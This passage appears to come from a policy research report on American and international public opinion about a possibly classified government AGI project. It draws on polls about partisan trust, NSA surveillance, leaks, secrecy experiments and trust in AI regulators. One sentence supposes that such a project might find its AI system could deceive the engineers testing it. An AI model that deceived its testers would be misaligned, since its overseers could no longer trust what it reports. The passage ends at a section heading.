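In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats who doubted the government's ability to regulate AI rose by 20 points between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Republicans fell by 9 points. The obvious cause is that Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025. Changes in AI policy may also have mattered, since Democrats who wanted strict rules had good reason to lose confidence in an administration that opposed them. Even with their own party in power, 61% of Republicans still had little confidence in the government's ability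 to regulate AI.

The same pattern appears in ratings unrelated to AI. In 2023, under Biden, Democrats rated 15 of 16 federal agencies more positively than Republicans did, according to Gallup's *Government Agency Ratings Remain Largely Negative* (2023). By September 2025, Republicans rated ten agencies much more positively than Democrats did, and Democrats were significantly more positive about only three. The Department of Defense is the clearest case among the likely operators. In 2024, no agency had a positive rating from a majority of Republicans. A year later, 74% of Republicans rated the department positively, compared with 26% of Democrats.

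This is a problem for any project that takes several years. One that began in 2027 or 2028, as Aschenbrenner expects, would come under a new president in January 2029. If that president came from the other party, many of the project's first supporters would probably become suspicious of it, and some of its critics would warm to it.

After Trump returned to office, Republicans' confidence in the military rose by 18 points and Democrats' fell by 21, according to Gallup's *Democrats' Confidence in U.S. Institutions Sinks to New Low* (2025). If each party accounts for about 30% of adults, these changes cancel to within a point, and total confidence did barely move, from 61% to 62%. Total support for a government AI project might stay similarly stable when the presidency changes parties. But a large part of the country would still distrust the project at any given time, and the opposing party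 would have a reason to cancel it or replace its leaders whenever it won power.

### Whether trust in the military is steadier

A stronger reply is that the military is an exception because people think of it as serving the country rather than a party.

Confidence in the military is steadier than confidence in the presidency. When Trump replaced Biden, Republicans' confidence in the presidency rose by 73 points and Democrats' fell by 58, while their confidence in the military changed by 18 and 21 points, respectively. Independents' confidence in the military changed by less than 10 points that year, and 61% of them still had high confidence in it in 2026. No other institution that might run an AGI project has that much support among independents.

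Public trust in the military, as measured by Gallup, fell from 74% in 2018 to 72% in 2020 and 60% by 2023, and has stayed within two points of that since. Part of the decline came between June 2021 and June 2022, when the United States withdrew from Afghanistan, which suggests that events as well as elections can reduce trust. An AI project that started with as much public trust as the military has now could lose some of it after a failed war or a serious AI accident.

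In June 2026, the gap between Republicans and Democrats in high confidence in the military was 46 points. This was smaller than the 70-point gap on the presidency, but most Democrats still did not have high confidence in the military. Only 45% of adults under 35 did, compared with 72% of those 55 and older. One survey can't show whether younger people will become more trusting as they age.

Gallup's job rating for the Department of Defense fell from 53% in 2023 to 50% in 2024 and 48% in 2025, and the new low that Jones reported in October 2026 must be below 48%. Confidence in "the military" was almost flat over the same period. The same president was in office for the 2025 and 2026 ratings, and Chalfant reported that cabinet agencies were losing support among Republicans too, so party loyalty didn't protect the agencies from a decline within a single term.

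Trust in the armed forces would probably survive a change of president better than trust in the White House, but it is less clear that this trust would extend to the department running the project. The intelligence agencies lack this advantage. In YouGov's survey, fewer than three in ten people called the CIA or the NSA trustworthy, and independents trusted them about as little as Democrats did.

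People might also trust a project more because of its staff. *Trust in government is sinking* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that even as trust in government fell, a record 65% of Americans in 2026 thought most civil servants were competent, and a record 61% thought most were committed to helping people like them. A project run by career scientists might benefit from this goodwill if people knew who was running it.

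Some public institutions have similar support in both parties. NASA was one in YouGov's survey, and Pew found only a 7-point gap on the Federal Reserve, which 53% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans viewed favorably. The Federal Reserve's independence from the president may help, and a project's founders could try to copy it. But legal protection doesn't guarantee bipartisan support. Congress gave the FBI director a ten-year term so that it could outlast a presidency, yet the parties' views of the bureau still differ by 24 points. The Federal Reserve also publicly announces and explains its decisions, which a classified project could not do.

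## Whether people accept secrecy

No pollster appears to have asked Americans whether they would accept a secret government program to build AI. The nearest recent questions, in ITIF's February 2026 survey of 1,976 adults, were about weapons and emergency laws, not secrecy. Of those surveyed, 49% supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and 21% favored deploying them. A larger share opposed (45%) than supported (35%) using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply with the government.

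Evidence of what people think about secrecy has to come from polls on openness at AI companies, polls on secret surveillance and experiments on secret foreign policy. All three share the weakness that describing a secret program to respondents reveals it, so the answers always come from people who know the secret.

### Openness from companies

Most Americans want AI companies to be open about safety. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of adults surveyed in June 2026 supported making companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same list of items included a federal power to block risky systems, which 81% supported. In a Public First poll, a majority of Americans also wanted companies to disclose details about their models and how they train them.

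In the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, 69% of voters supported making it illegal for a company to retaliate against an employee who leaks information to the public suggesting that the company is compromising safety. Support was 75% among Democrats and 68% among Republicans. The poll included 1,481 interviews, but its stated margin of error was 5 points, which means that weighting left it only as precise as a simple random sample of about 385 people. That is precise enough to show majority support, but the gap between the parties could be due to chance.

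People who want this much openness from companies might accept less from a government laboratory. Publication is one of the few ways the public can check on a private company. A government laboratory would also answer to congressional committees, inspectors general and courts, and some people might think those checks were enough.

The questions about companies also left out the main argument for secrecy, that enemies read published results too. A safety test can show which attacks a model is good at planning or which of its defenses are easy to get around. In another AI Policy Institute survey, 70% of voters wanted companies to protect powerful models from foreign governments. Wanting both this protection and published results is consistent only if the results leave out whatever a spy could use, and Verasight did not ask what companies should leave out.

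In Pew's February 2026 survey, more Americans doubted the government's ability to regulate AI than doubted companies' ability to develop it responsibly. Someone who doubts the government more might want more openness from a government laboratory than from OpenAI.

Public First's results show that support for rules on companies doesn't carry over to government programs. More respondents thought increasing government funding for AI research was a bad idea than a good one. Only two other policies in the survey, a tax on using AI models and a ban on new AI research, got that response. Public First also found that 44% of Americans had not known that leading AI companies were trying to create superintelligence. The companies have talked openly about this goal for years, so much of the public might know little about a government project even if it weren't classified.

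### Secret surveillance

The best record of how Americans react to a real secret program comes from polls about NSA surveillance. Newspapers revealed one of the agency's programs around the end of 2005, under George W. Bush, and Edward Snowden, a former government contractor, revealed others in June 2013, under Barack Obama. Pollsters were surveying the public within weeks of the first story and within days of the second.

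In January 2006, ABC News and the Washington Post asked about the NSA "secretly listening in on telephone calls and reading e-mails" of people suspected of involvement with terrorism, "without first getting court approval". Of those polled, 51% called this an acceptable way to investigate terrorism and 47% called it unacceptable. For *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-Terror Tactic* (2013), Pew Research Center asked 1,004 adults about the NSA getting "secret court orders to track telephone call records of MILLIONS of Americans", which 56% found acceptable and 41% did not.

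The total hardly changed between the two polls, but the parties switched sides. The table also includes two other questions that pollsters asked under both presidents.

| | NSA program acceptable, 2006 → 2013 | Government should be able to monitor everyone's email, 2002 → 2013 | Would feel that collection of their data violated their privacy, 2006 → 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 51% → 56% | 45% → 45% | 57% → 63% |
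| Republicans | 75% → 52% | 53% → 45% | 28% → 68% |
| Democrats | 37% → 64% | 41% → 53% | 77% → 53% |
| Independents | 44% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 61% → 69% |

Some of the switch in the first column could be principled, because the programs were different. A Democrat who cared most about court approval had a reason to prefer the 2013 program. A Republican who was happy for the NSA to listen to terrorism suspects could consistently object to it tracking millions of ordinary people. But these reasons would explain why the parties moved in opposite directions only if Democrats cared mainly about courts and Republicans mainly about the number of people affected.

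The email question is a cleaner test because Pew asked about the same power both times, monitoring "everyone's email and other online activities" if officials said it might prevent attacks. The parties again moved in opposite directions, but by 8 and 12 points instead of 23 and 27. The 2013 margins of error for this question were 9.2 points for Republicans and 7.6 for Democrats, so neither change would be convincing without the other columns. The first interviews also took place ten months after the September 11 attacks, when fear of terrorism was high. The largest swing is on privacy, where the share of Republicans who would feel violated more than doubled. The wording of that question changed too, since the 2006 version was about telephone companies giving records to the government.

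The polls suggest that which party holds the White House has a large effect on how much secret government activity people will accept, although differences in the programs and the wording make the exact size unclear. *Partisan Context and Procedural Values* (2020) supports this with a large election survey that asked the same Americans, before and after the 2016 election, whether presidents should have an easier or a harder time hiding documents from the public. Because the same people answered both times, any change cannot come from differences between samples. The study argues that people want fewer limits on a president they support and more limits on one they oppose. If that is right, support for keeping an AI project classified would shift from one party's supporters to the other's when the presidency changes parties, and trust in the agencies running it probably would too.

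#### Whether the leaks served the public

Opinions about a surveillance program don't show what people think about hiding it. Pew Research Center's *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted* (2013) has the closest question, from a survey of 1,512 adults a week after the first survey. Releasing the classified information "serves the public interest" according to 49% of respondents, while 44% said it "harms the public interest". The 5-point lead is within the margin of error for the difference between two answers, so the public was about evenly divided.

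Republicans and Democrats had similar views of the leak, even though they disagreed about the program. The leak served the public interest according to 49% of Republicans, 50% of Democrats and 49% of independents. But 58% of Democrats approved of the data collection, compared with 45% of Republicans. Party loyalty may affect people's views of what the government does more than their views of whether they should know about it. Opinions of the leak differed more by age, with 60% of adults under 30 and 36% of those 65 and older saying it served the public interest. They also differed more within the parties than between them. Liberal Democrats and Republicans who agreed with the Tea Party, a movement against big government, both favored the leak more than their party's moderates did.

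Two and a half years earlier, Pew had asked the same question about WikiLeaks publishing classified documents on American diplomacy. Only 29% said this served the public interest, and 53% said it did harm. The 20-point difference between the leaks is far too large to be chance. The diplomatic documents were mostly about relations with other governments, while the NSA leak revealed a program that affected the respondents themselves. In the 2013 survey, 54% thought the government had probably collected data about their own calls or messages. A likely explanation is that people are more willing to see a secret exposed when it concerns something the government is doing to them. AGI would affect nearly everyone's work and safety, so a hidden AGI project would be more like the NSA program in this respect.

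Despite public sympathy for the leak, 54% of Americans wanted the government to pursue a criminal case against the leaker, and 38% did not. Support for prosecution was 59% in each party. By contrast, 69% of voters would protect an AI company's employee who leaked safety concerns. The questions differed, because the AI Policy Institute asked about losing a job and specified that the leak was about safety, whereas Pew asked about a criminal charge and mentioned only "classified information". Still, this is the best available reason to think that Americans hold government secrets and company secrets to different standards. An engineer who revealed a danger in a classified AGI project might get less public support than one who did the same at Anthropic.

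Approval of the data collection held steady as people learned more about it, at 48% in mid-June and 50% in mid-July, when 44% disapproved. But in July, Pew Research Center (2013) found for the first time since it began asking in 2004 that more people were concerned that anti-terrorism policies restricted civil liberties too much than that they did not go far enough to protect the country (35%). So secrecy lost the agencies some goodwill over the summer but did not turn a majority against the program.

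The political groups that approved of the program most were also the most likely to think it worked. In mid-June, 59% of Democrats believed it had helped prevent terrorist attacks, compared with 52% of Republicans and 48% of independents. But people who already liked the program may have been more willing to believe it worked. A researcher has to control both results and secrecy to find out which matters more.

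### Whether people punish secrecy or failure

In *Why So Secretive*, the political scientist Rachel Myrick looked for a "transparency norm", a preference for openness for its own sake, in public attitudes toward secret military and financial help to foreign rebels. Ordinary polls can't isolate such a preference. In a 2012 poll she cites, Americans were more willing to attack Iran openly than to use covert action against its nuclear program, but they may have doubted that covert action would work or disliked the methods they associated with it.

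Myrick ran three experiments online in November 2018, with 1,000 adults in each. Every respondent read two invented crises, one about a repressive dictator and one about a civil war that threatened to spread. In one of them the government informed the public about its operation, and in the other it kept the operation "completely secret from the American public". Each crisis came in two stages:

1. Respondents read what the government had decided to do and rated their approval from 1 ("disapprove strongly") to 7 ("approve strongly").
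2. They then read that no American lives had been lost, that many civilians had died and that after a year the operation had either succeeded or failed, chosen at random. They rated their approval again.

In the second experiment, some respondents were told that more than 80% of the public opposed interfering. In the third, the secret version was changed so that the government hid the operation even though military experts agreed that secrecy would not affect its outcome. The table shows how many points each factor moved the average rating on the seven-point scale.

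| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before people knew the outcome | Effect of secrecy after they knew it | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secret operation | −0.59 | −0.18 | +1.20 |
| 2. Secret operation, sometimes against public opinion | −0.58 | −0.27 | +1.21 |
| 3. Secret operation with no advantage from secrecy | −0.89 | −0.50 | +1.19 |

Respondents gave lower ratings to operations that were secret or that failed, and failure lowered ratings more. Once respondents knew the outcome, success mattered 2.4 to 6.6 times as much as secrecy. In the first experiment, an open operation that failed got an average rating of 3.2 and a secret one that succeeded got 4.2, so a good result more than made up for the secrecy. The gap was smaller in the third experiment, with 3.3 for the open failure and 4.0 for the secret success. Myrick concludes that leaders who expect to succeed have a reason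 to act in secret even if they think the public may find out.

For an AGI project, the ratings from before the outcome was known are more relevant, because the public would have to judge the project while it was running. In the first experiment, secrecy lowered the average of these ratings from about 4.2, just above the neutral point, to about 3.6, just below it. That effect is moderate, but it is enough to turn slight approval into slight disapproval.

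The government's reason for secrecy also matters. Hiding an operation for no practical benefit lowered its rating by 0.89 points, about 0.3 more than hiding it without explanation. People who learned that a needlessly secret operation had succeeded still rated it about 0.6 points below an open one that had succeeded.

Respondents in the second experiment did not seem to object more to secrecy when the public opposed the project. News of public opposition lowered approval by about 0.3 points, but it did not increase the drop in approval caused by secrecy. The estimated drop was smaller when the public was opposed, though the difference was not statistically significant.

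People rated the operation a second time right after reading the outcome, which could have inflated the effect of success. Myrick checked this with a fourth sample of 1,000 adults who read everything at once and gave a single rating. In this sample, the effect of secrecy was even smaller, and success mattered at least four times as much.

It is harder to say how far this applies to AI. In Myrick's scenarios, the harm fell on foreign civilians, the operation was over in a year and everyone could see whether the dictator had gone. People rating an AGI project would be exposed to the risks themselves, and they might never agree on what counted as success. If the United States built AGI before China and millions of Americans then lost their jobs, people would disagree about which result to judge the project by. If the project ended in a disaster of the kind that signatories of the Statement on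 Superintelligence fear, later ratings would not matter.

#### Other experiments

*Democratic Peace and Covert Military Force* (Carnegie, Kertzer and Yarhi-Milo, 2023) tested a harder case, covert force against another democracy. Respondents did not object as strongly as many international relations theorists assume citizens of democracies would. Even respondents who valued transparency most were torn between that and the practical benefits they expected from covert action. This fits Myrick's results and suggests that general support for openness, like that in the polls on AI companies, can weaken when people think secrecy would help.

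In an experiment with American adults, Myrick (2023), in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, randomly varied the government's reason for negotiating in secret. People were generally averse to secrecy, but they found it more acceptable when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

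*Estimating the causal effect of transparency on policy evaluations*, a German experiment prompted by mass protests against international trade talks, compared an agreement that governments had negotiated openly with an identical one negotiated behind closed doors. People were almost 16 percent less likely to approve of the second. Myrick also found that secrecy lowers approval when the outcome is the same. The drop in approval may be more important for trade because people expect a trade agreement to affect their own jobs and food, and they would expect the same of AGI.

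Governments also rarely keep a secret completely, and often release part of it through unnamed officials. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) calls this "quasi-secrecy" and argues, from two survey experiments with nationally representative samples, that such statements can raise support for military force because people take them as a sign that the policy is succeeding. A government that classified its AI project could therefore improve its ratings by selectively releasing good news. A poll taken afterwards would measure approval of the project as officials had described it.

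### Secret methods or a secret project

A classified AGI project could hide its technical details, test results, purpose or existence. Supporters and critics of secrecy tend to have different kinds of secrecy in mind, and both can make a strong case.

One argument that people would accept secrecy for dangerous technical details is that large majorities want to keep powerful AI away from foreign enemies, which can't happen if the builders publish instructions for copying it. Protecting sensitive information is one of the justifications for secrecy that Myrick's respondents found more legitimate, and few people thought that publishing the diplomatic cables had served the public. Although 89% want companies to publish safety results, a company can do that without releasing the model or the code. Busby, a professor of public affairs, reports from a poll on the intelligence agencies that Americans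 broadly support using all lawful means to collect intelligence, though they are less sure that the agencies respect privacy. A classified laboratory with lawful limits would need roughly the same attitude from the public.

The weak point in this case is that the people deciding what counts as a dangerous technical detail would be those with the most to hide. If the project found that its system could deceive the engineers testing it, that finding would be both a technical detail and what the public most needed to know. People may agree to secrecy for weapon designs and later discover that officials used the same rule to cover up an accident.

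People might reject secrecy about the project's existence, purpose and risks because it resembles the kinds of secrecy they like least. Foreign spies might well detect a project that used a large share of the country's computer chips and many of its best-known researchers, so the secret would be kept mainly from Americans. That resembles secrecy meant to avoid criticism at home, which Myrick's negotiation study found less acceptable, and needless secrecy, which her respondents punished hardest. The project's goal is also unpopular. Only 23% of Americans in Public First's survey thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea.

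An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, makes a version of this argument about the long term, claiming that secret, centralized and militarized development would do more than anything else to make the public suspicious of AI. Its example is nuclear power, which caused 11 deaths in the United States over 70 years but lost the public's trust because people associated it with nuclear weapons and feared the invisible effects of radiation. The example offers some support, but nuclear power also had widely publicized accidents, whose effect is hard to separate from that of the weapons program's secrecy.

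The evidence is stronger for the first case than for the second. Nothing in the surveillance polls or the experiments suggests that most Americans would reject a program just because officials had hidden it. About half thought that exposing the NSA's programs was good for the public, and about half approved of the programs. People would probably dislike a hidden project more than an acknowledged one with secret methods, and their dislike would probably fade if the project turned out well. The prediction that it would fade is based on a comparison with foreign operations, which may not hold for a technology that people expect to change their own lives.

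A single experiment could show how much the type of secret matters. It would begin by asking people to suppose that the federal government was building AI able to match people at most intellectual work. Respondents would then read one of four endings, chosen at random:

- The government would publish its methods and the results of its safety tests.
- It would keep secret the technical details that could help another country copy the system, and publish the results of its safety tests.
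- It would keep secret both the technical details and what its tests found about the dangers.
- It would keep the entire program secret, including the fact that it existed.

Everyone would then choose support, oppose, "not sure" or "no opinion". With 1,300 people per ending, 5,200 in all, the difference between any two endings would again be accurate to within 5 points.

If support barely fell from the first ending to the second but dropped sharply at the third, people would be accepting secret methods but not secret risks. A drop at the second would mean that many object even to the secrecy that is easiest to justify. A drop only at the fourth would mean that people accept nearly any secrecy as long as officials admit that the project exists. If support was the same for all four, secrecy would matter less than whether people want the government to build AGI at all. The experiment should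 also randomly assign whether the president in the scenario is a Republican or a Democrat. Otherwise respondents would picture whoever was in office, and the surveillance polls suggest that this alone could shift each party's answers more than the endings do.

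## Opinion outside the United States

If the U.S. government kept an AGI project secret, people in other countries would live with the results, which could include new weapons, lost jobs or a system nobody could control, but they could not vote out the leaders responsible. No known survey outside the United States has covered a classified AGI project. However, pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries whom they trust to regulate AI, and the answers show how trust in the United States compares with trust in other powers.

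### Whom people trust to make the rules

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries. Between January 8 and April 26, 2025, interviewers surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States, mostly by telephone in richer countries and in person elsewhere. They asked how much people trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively", and respondents could say they were not sure. Pew asked Americans the same question that March. The medians below are the results for the middle country when all 25 are ranked.

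| Regulator | Median share with a lot of or some trust | Median share with little or no trust | Most trusting country | Least trusting country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own country | 55% | 32% | India, 89% | Greece, 22% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | Nigeria, 72% | Brazil, 26% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | Nigeria, 79% | France, 21% |
| China | 27% | 60% | Nigeria, 79% | Japan, 7% |

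In 15 of the 24 foreign countries, more people distrusted the United States than trusted it. These included Australia (67% to 30%) and Canada (56% to 33%), two of its closest allies. Trust was much higher in Israel (70%), India (64%) and Kenya (62%). More people trusted China than the United States in Indonesia, Turkey, South Africa and Mexico, by 14 points in Mexico.

These answers depend heavily on people's general opinion of each country. Among Turks with a favorable view of the United States, 57% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view. Answers also differ by political leaning. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States, compared with 15% of those on the left. The interviews began twelve days before Trump returned to office, so some of that gap may reflect opinions of him, and it could shrink or reverse under a Democratic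 president. The survey also predates the White House accord and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, either of which could have changed people's minds.

### Whether Americans trust their government least

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Singapore had the highest, at 81%, and the average was 54%.

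The figures come from the polling company Ipsos (2025), which surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between March 21 and April 4, 2025, the same spring as the Pew survey and a year before Stanford's report. The United States ranked last, but Japan had 32% and Hungary 33%. The survey averaged about 770 people per country, which gives a margin of error of at least 3 points, so any of the three could really be last.

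In the Pew survey, 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI, and the share who trusted their own country was lower in five other countries. Greece, where it was lowest, was not in the Ipsos survey. The two surveys also worded the question differently. Pew named the country, while Ipsos asked about the government. Someone can trust German courts and regulators while disliking the politicians in office, which may be why 70% of Germans trusted "Germany" and only 49% trusted their government. Trust was also lower in the Ipsos survey among Canadians (40%, compared with 64% in Pew's) and Hungarians (33%, compared with 56%). Pew's other surveys of Americans fit this explanation. In March 2025, 47% had little or no trust in "the United States" as a regulator, a smaller share than doubted "the U.S. government" in 2024 and 2026, although those two surveys asked about confidence instead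 of trust, which may account for some of the difference.

The wording can't explain the results in Latin America, where people trusted their government more than their country. In Argentina, 33% trusted the country and 61% trusted the government. The surveys probably reached different people, since Pew interviewed Argentines in person, while Ipsos surveys most countries online. Stanford HAI warns, about another online survey, that online samples in emerging economies can contain too many young, urban and educated people.

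In both surveys, Americans trusted their own authorities less than people in a typical country trusted theirs, by 11 points in one and 23 in the other.

### Britain and Europe

The most relevant European polling is about rules for AI, and no known British or European poll asks who should own or operate the most advanced systems. English, Posthofen and colleagues, in a YouGov paper on 12 Western countries, asked people to choose between two priorities:

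- effective government regulation, at the price of slower progress in AI;
- freedom to develop AI and other new technology, at the price of a less regulated industry.

Pollsters also asked people outside the United States whether their authorities should enforce rules on Big Tech companies at the risk of annoying Trump, or ease off to improve relations with him. The table gives the results for six countries, with the share favoring enforcement listed first.

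| Country | Regulate AI, or develop it freely | Enforce Big Tech rules, or ease off for Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 78% to 8% | 75% to 9% |
| Australia | 76% to 10% | 74% to 11% |
| Spain | 73% to 16% | 65% to 18% |
| United States | 71% to 14% | not asked |
| Germany | 59% to 19% | 64% to 11% |
| Romania | 55% to 20% | 43% to 29% |

Spaniards were among the most positive about AI in the study, but they still chose regulation by more than four to one. The Annenberg survey similarly found that Americans could like AI and want more control over it.

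YouGov's *Thinking about the development of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a larger British poll, asked 4,668 adults on February 19, 2026 which view came closest to their own. They split 79%, 8% and 13%. The first two figures nearly match the 78% and 8% in the paper, so YouGov probably offered the same two statements and a "don't know" option. The one-point difference is within the margin of error.

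These majorities are easy to overinterpret. As in the AI Policy Institute's American polls, someone who wanted a state laboratory would probably have chosen regulation too. Most respondents were probably not thinking of AGI, either. English and colleagues note that governments were then dealing with social media bans for children and with sexualized images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. In a nine-country survey from summer 2025, YouGov asked respondents to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Robots or AI were picked by 13%, compared with 14% for the death of the bees and 61% for nuclear war.

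The majority also changes when a survey question offers a different choice. In a survey by Ipsos and Google, reported by Stanford HAI, 58% of people worldwide put advances in science and medicine first, and 41% put protecting industries through regulation first. In this question, regulation meant shielding businesses from AI, and the alternative was scientific and medical progress rather than a less regulated industry. Europeans strongly support regulation when asked whether to restrain the technology industry, but they may not put it ahead of every benefit that AI offers.

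### China, India, Japan and Singapore

Neither multi-country survey shows whether Chinese people trust their government with AI. Pew did not survey China. Stanford HAI reports some Ipsos data from China, including that 78% of Chinese respondents expected AI to save them time, but its chart of trust in government omits China.

Even a published figure would be hard to interpret, because a high level of trust would mix real approval with caution. A Chinese respondent risks nothing by saying that AI saves time, but can't be sure who will see an answer that criticizes the government. Researchers sometimes get around this with a list experiment. They give half the sample three harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. The other half gets the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government to control AI". If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on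 average and the second with 2.3, then about 50% agree with the sensitive one, although no individual has revealed an opinion. The method needs a much larger sample than a direct question, because the answers to the harmless statements add noise.

Indians can criticize their government more freely, but many of those who trust it to regulate AI may know little about the technology. Poushter and colleagues found that 89% trusted India to regulate AI, including 71% who had a lot of trust. Yet only 14% had heard a lot about AI and 32% a little, while 35% had heard nothing and 19% did not answer. At least 43% of Indian adults (89 minus 46) must therefore have expressed trust without having said that they had heard of AI. The interviewer had just described AI to them as technology that learns human tasks such as recognizing speech or pictures, which is much narrower than AGI. Interviews in India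 also took place face to face, and respondents may have found it awkward to tell a visitor that they didn't trust their own country. Ipsos' *Trust and transparency emerge key cornerstones of AI usage among Indians* (2025) gives a lower figure of 65% for trust in the government.

In the Pew survey, Japan had the largest share of people who had heard a lot about AI, at 53%. Yet 21% of Japanese respondents were not sure whether they trusted their own country to regulate it, compared with 3% of Indians. Another 41% trusted Japan and 39% did not. More than a third had no view on the EU. The only clear majority was on China, which 73% distrusted.

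The most relevant Asian evidence on a national project comes from Singapore. *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), reports on a national online survey of adult residents. They trusted the national government, local universities and the Singapore military to oversee the use, research and governance of AI, and had little confidence in the United States, China or international organizations. The question is closer to AGI development than Pew's because it includes research and the military, though overseeing research can mean checking research done by others. One party has governed Singapore since before independence, so respondents had no other party's government to compare it with, and some may have been cautious about criticizing it.

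### Trusting a government to build AI

People may trust a government to regulate AI but not to build AGI, or the reverse. A regulator has to stop others from doing harm, so it needs enough expertise to check what companies tell it and enough independence to refuse them. A government that builds AGI needs engineers, money and good security. It also needs self-restraint, because it would control the system itself and few outsiders could check on a classified project. In 2018, for example, Americans had more confidence in their military to build AI than in the federal government to manage it.

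People outside the United States have more reason than Americans to judge American regulation of AI separately from American possession of the most powerful AI. A Canadian might welcome American rules for OpenAI because they would restrain products that Canadians use. But an American AGI would give more power to a government that Canadians don't elect, and Washington could use it against their interests in a trade dispute. A South Korean who relies on American troops for protection might want the United States to have the most powerful AI and have no opinion of its rules for chatbots.

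Trust in the EU is the least likely to carry over from regulation to government control of AI. The EU is known for writing technology rules and does not build frontier AI, so the median of 53% who trust it are probably judging its rules. Distrust may carry over better, because people who doubt that Washington would restrain American companies have good reason to doubt that it would restrain itself.

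### American, allied and other projects

The countries in the next table are wealthy American allies that could plausibly take part in a joint project. The figures, from Poushter and colleagues, are the shares of people with a lot of or some trust in each regulator.

| Country | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 64% | 57% | 33% | 17% |
| Britain | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% |
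| Australia | 65% | 59% | 30% | 15% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| Netherlands | 68% | 68% | 35% | 25% |
| France | 47% | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| South Korea | 55% | 53% | 58% | 21% |

A purely American project would begin with little goodwill in most of these countries. Washington could start one without their approval, but it would need their cooperation. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI systems use. Neither the Pew nor the Ipsos survey included Taiwan. Allied governments often cooperate on security against public opinion, though, and their voters might still prefer an American AGI to a Chinese one. The public in all eight countries trusted the United States more than China, by only 4 points in France but by 34 in Japan and 37 in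 South Korea.

A project run jointly by several allies would probably be more acceptable abroad than an American one, as long as the allies shared in the decisions and were not just suppliers. The EU, the closest thing on Pew's list to a body in which countries pool authority, was more trusted than the United States in every country in the table except South Korea, although the 2-point gap in Japan is too small to be meaningful. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own country (44%), and a partnership also did better than the U.S. government in the RAND survey. Singapore's results, however, suggest that not everyone prefers international bodies.

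The analogy is imperfect because the EU publishes its laws and debates them in a parliament, which a classified alliance would not do. Allied support would also depend on elections in several countries. In Germany, 43% of people who liked the far-right party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU, compared with 78% of those who didn't. Supporters of far-right parties in Europe also generally trusted the United States more than other people did. A change of government in Germany could therefore give more influence to voters who prefer American leadership to a shared European role.

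A European project would have solid public trust in Germany and the Netherlands but not in Greece, where 58% distrusted the EU, or Italy, where trust and distrust were tied at 42%. A Chinese project would face distrust in most of the countries surveyed, although majorities in Nigeria, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa trusted China to regulate AI. In 19 countries, adults under 35 trusted China more than those over 50 did. In Spain, 54% of the younger group trusted China, compared with 21% of the older group. If young people keep that view as they age, a Chinese project could become more acceptable abroad.

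## How far the answers depend on wording and knowledge

Many of the Indians who told Pew they trusted their country to regulate AI had not said they had heard of it. People often answer questions about things they know little about, and hardly anyone has had a reason to think about a classified AGI project. Existing polls can help judge public support for such a project only if the answers would stay much the same if the questions were worded differently or people knew more.

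### Opinions made up on the spot

Political scientists trace the idea of non-attitudes to Philip Converse. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), he compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people had switched sides. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their answers would have matched less well over four years than over two, but they matched about equally well. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion and gave essentially random answers to oblige the interviewer.

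People can give the same answer to a poll question twice and still be guessing. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question twice and 30 switch sides. If nobody's real opinion changed, those 30 were guessing. Guessers repeat their answer about half the time, so about 30 of the people who didn't switch should also have been guessing. That leaves only about 40 people with real opinions, although 70 gave the same answer both times. In Converse's data, the question that best fit this pattern was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, which is a question about what the government should own and run.

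Zaller and Feldman (1992) reported similar instability. When interviewers asked people the same questions six months later, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer, and about 30% would have done so by chance. On Converse's assumptions, 21% to 36% of respondents had real opinions.

Other researchers reject that conclusion. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reply that used the same three rounds of interviews, argued that a person's answers can vary over time even if the person has an attitude. Zaller and Feldman argue that most people hold several conflicting views and answer from whichever comes to mind first. Someone who fears both China and the Pentagon might support a government AI project one day and oppose it another without guessing either time.

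Survey questions can easily elicit opinions that people did not already hold. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer explicitly offered the option of having no opinion. Bishop's group later argued that people were guessing what a law with that name might do rather than answering at random. When the Washington Post repeated the experiment in 1995, it told some respondents that President Clinton wanted the repeal and others that Republicans in Congress did, and people tended to side with their own party.

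A question about a classified AGI project would invite the same kind of guess. Respondents would have to imagine the project, and many would probably answer based on how they feel about the government or the president. The answers would mostly measure attitudes other than opinion about AGI.

### What Americans knew about superintelligence

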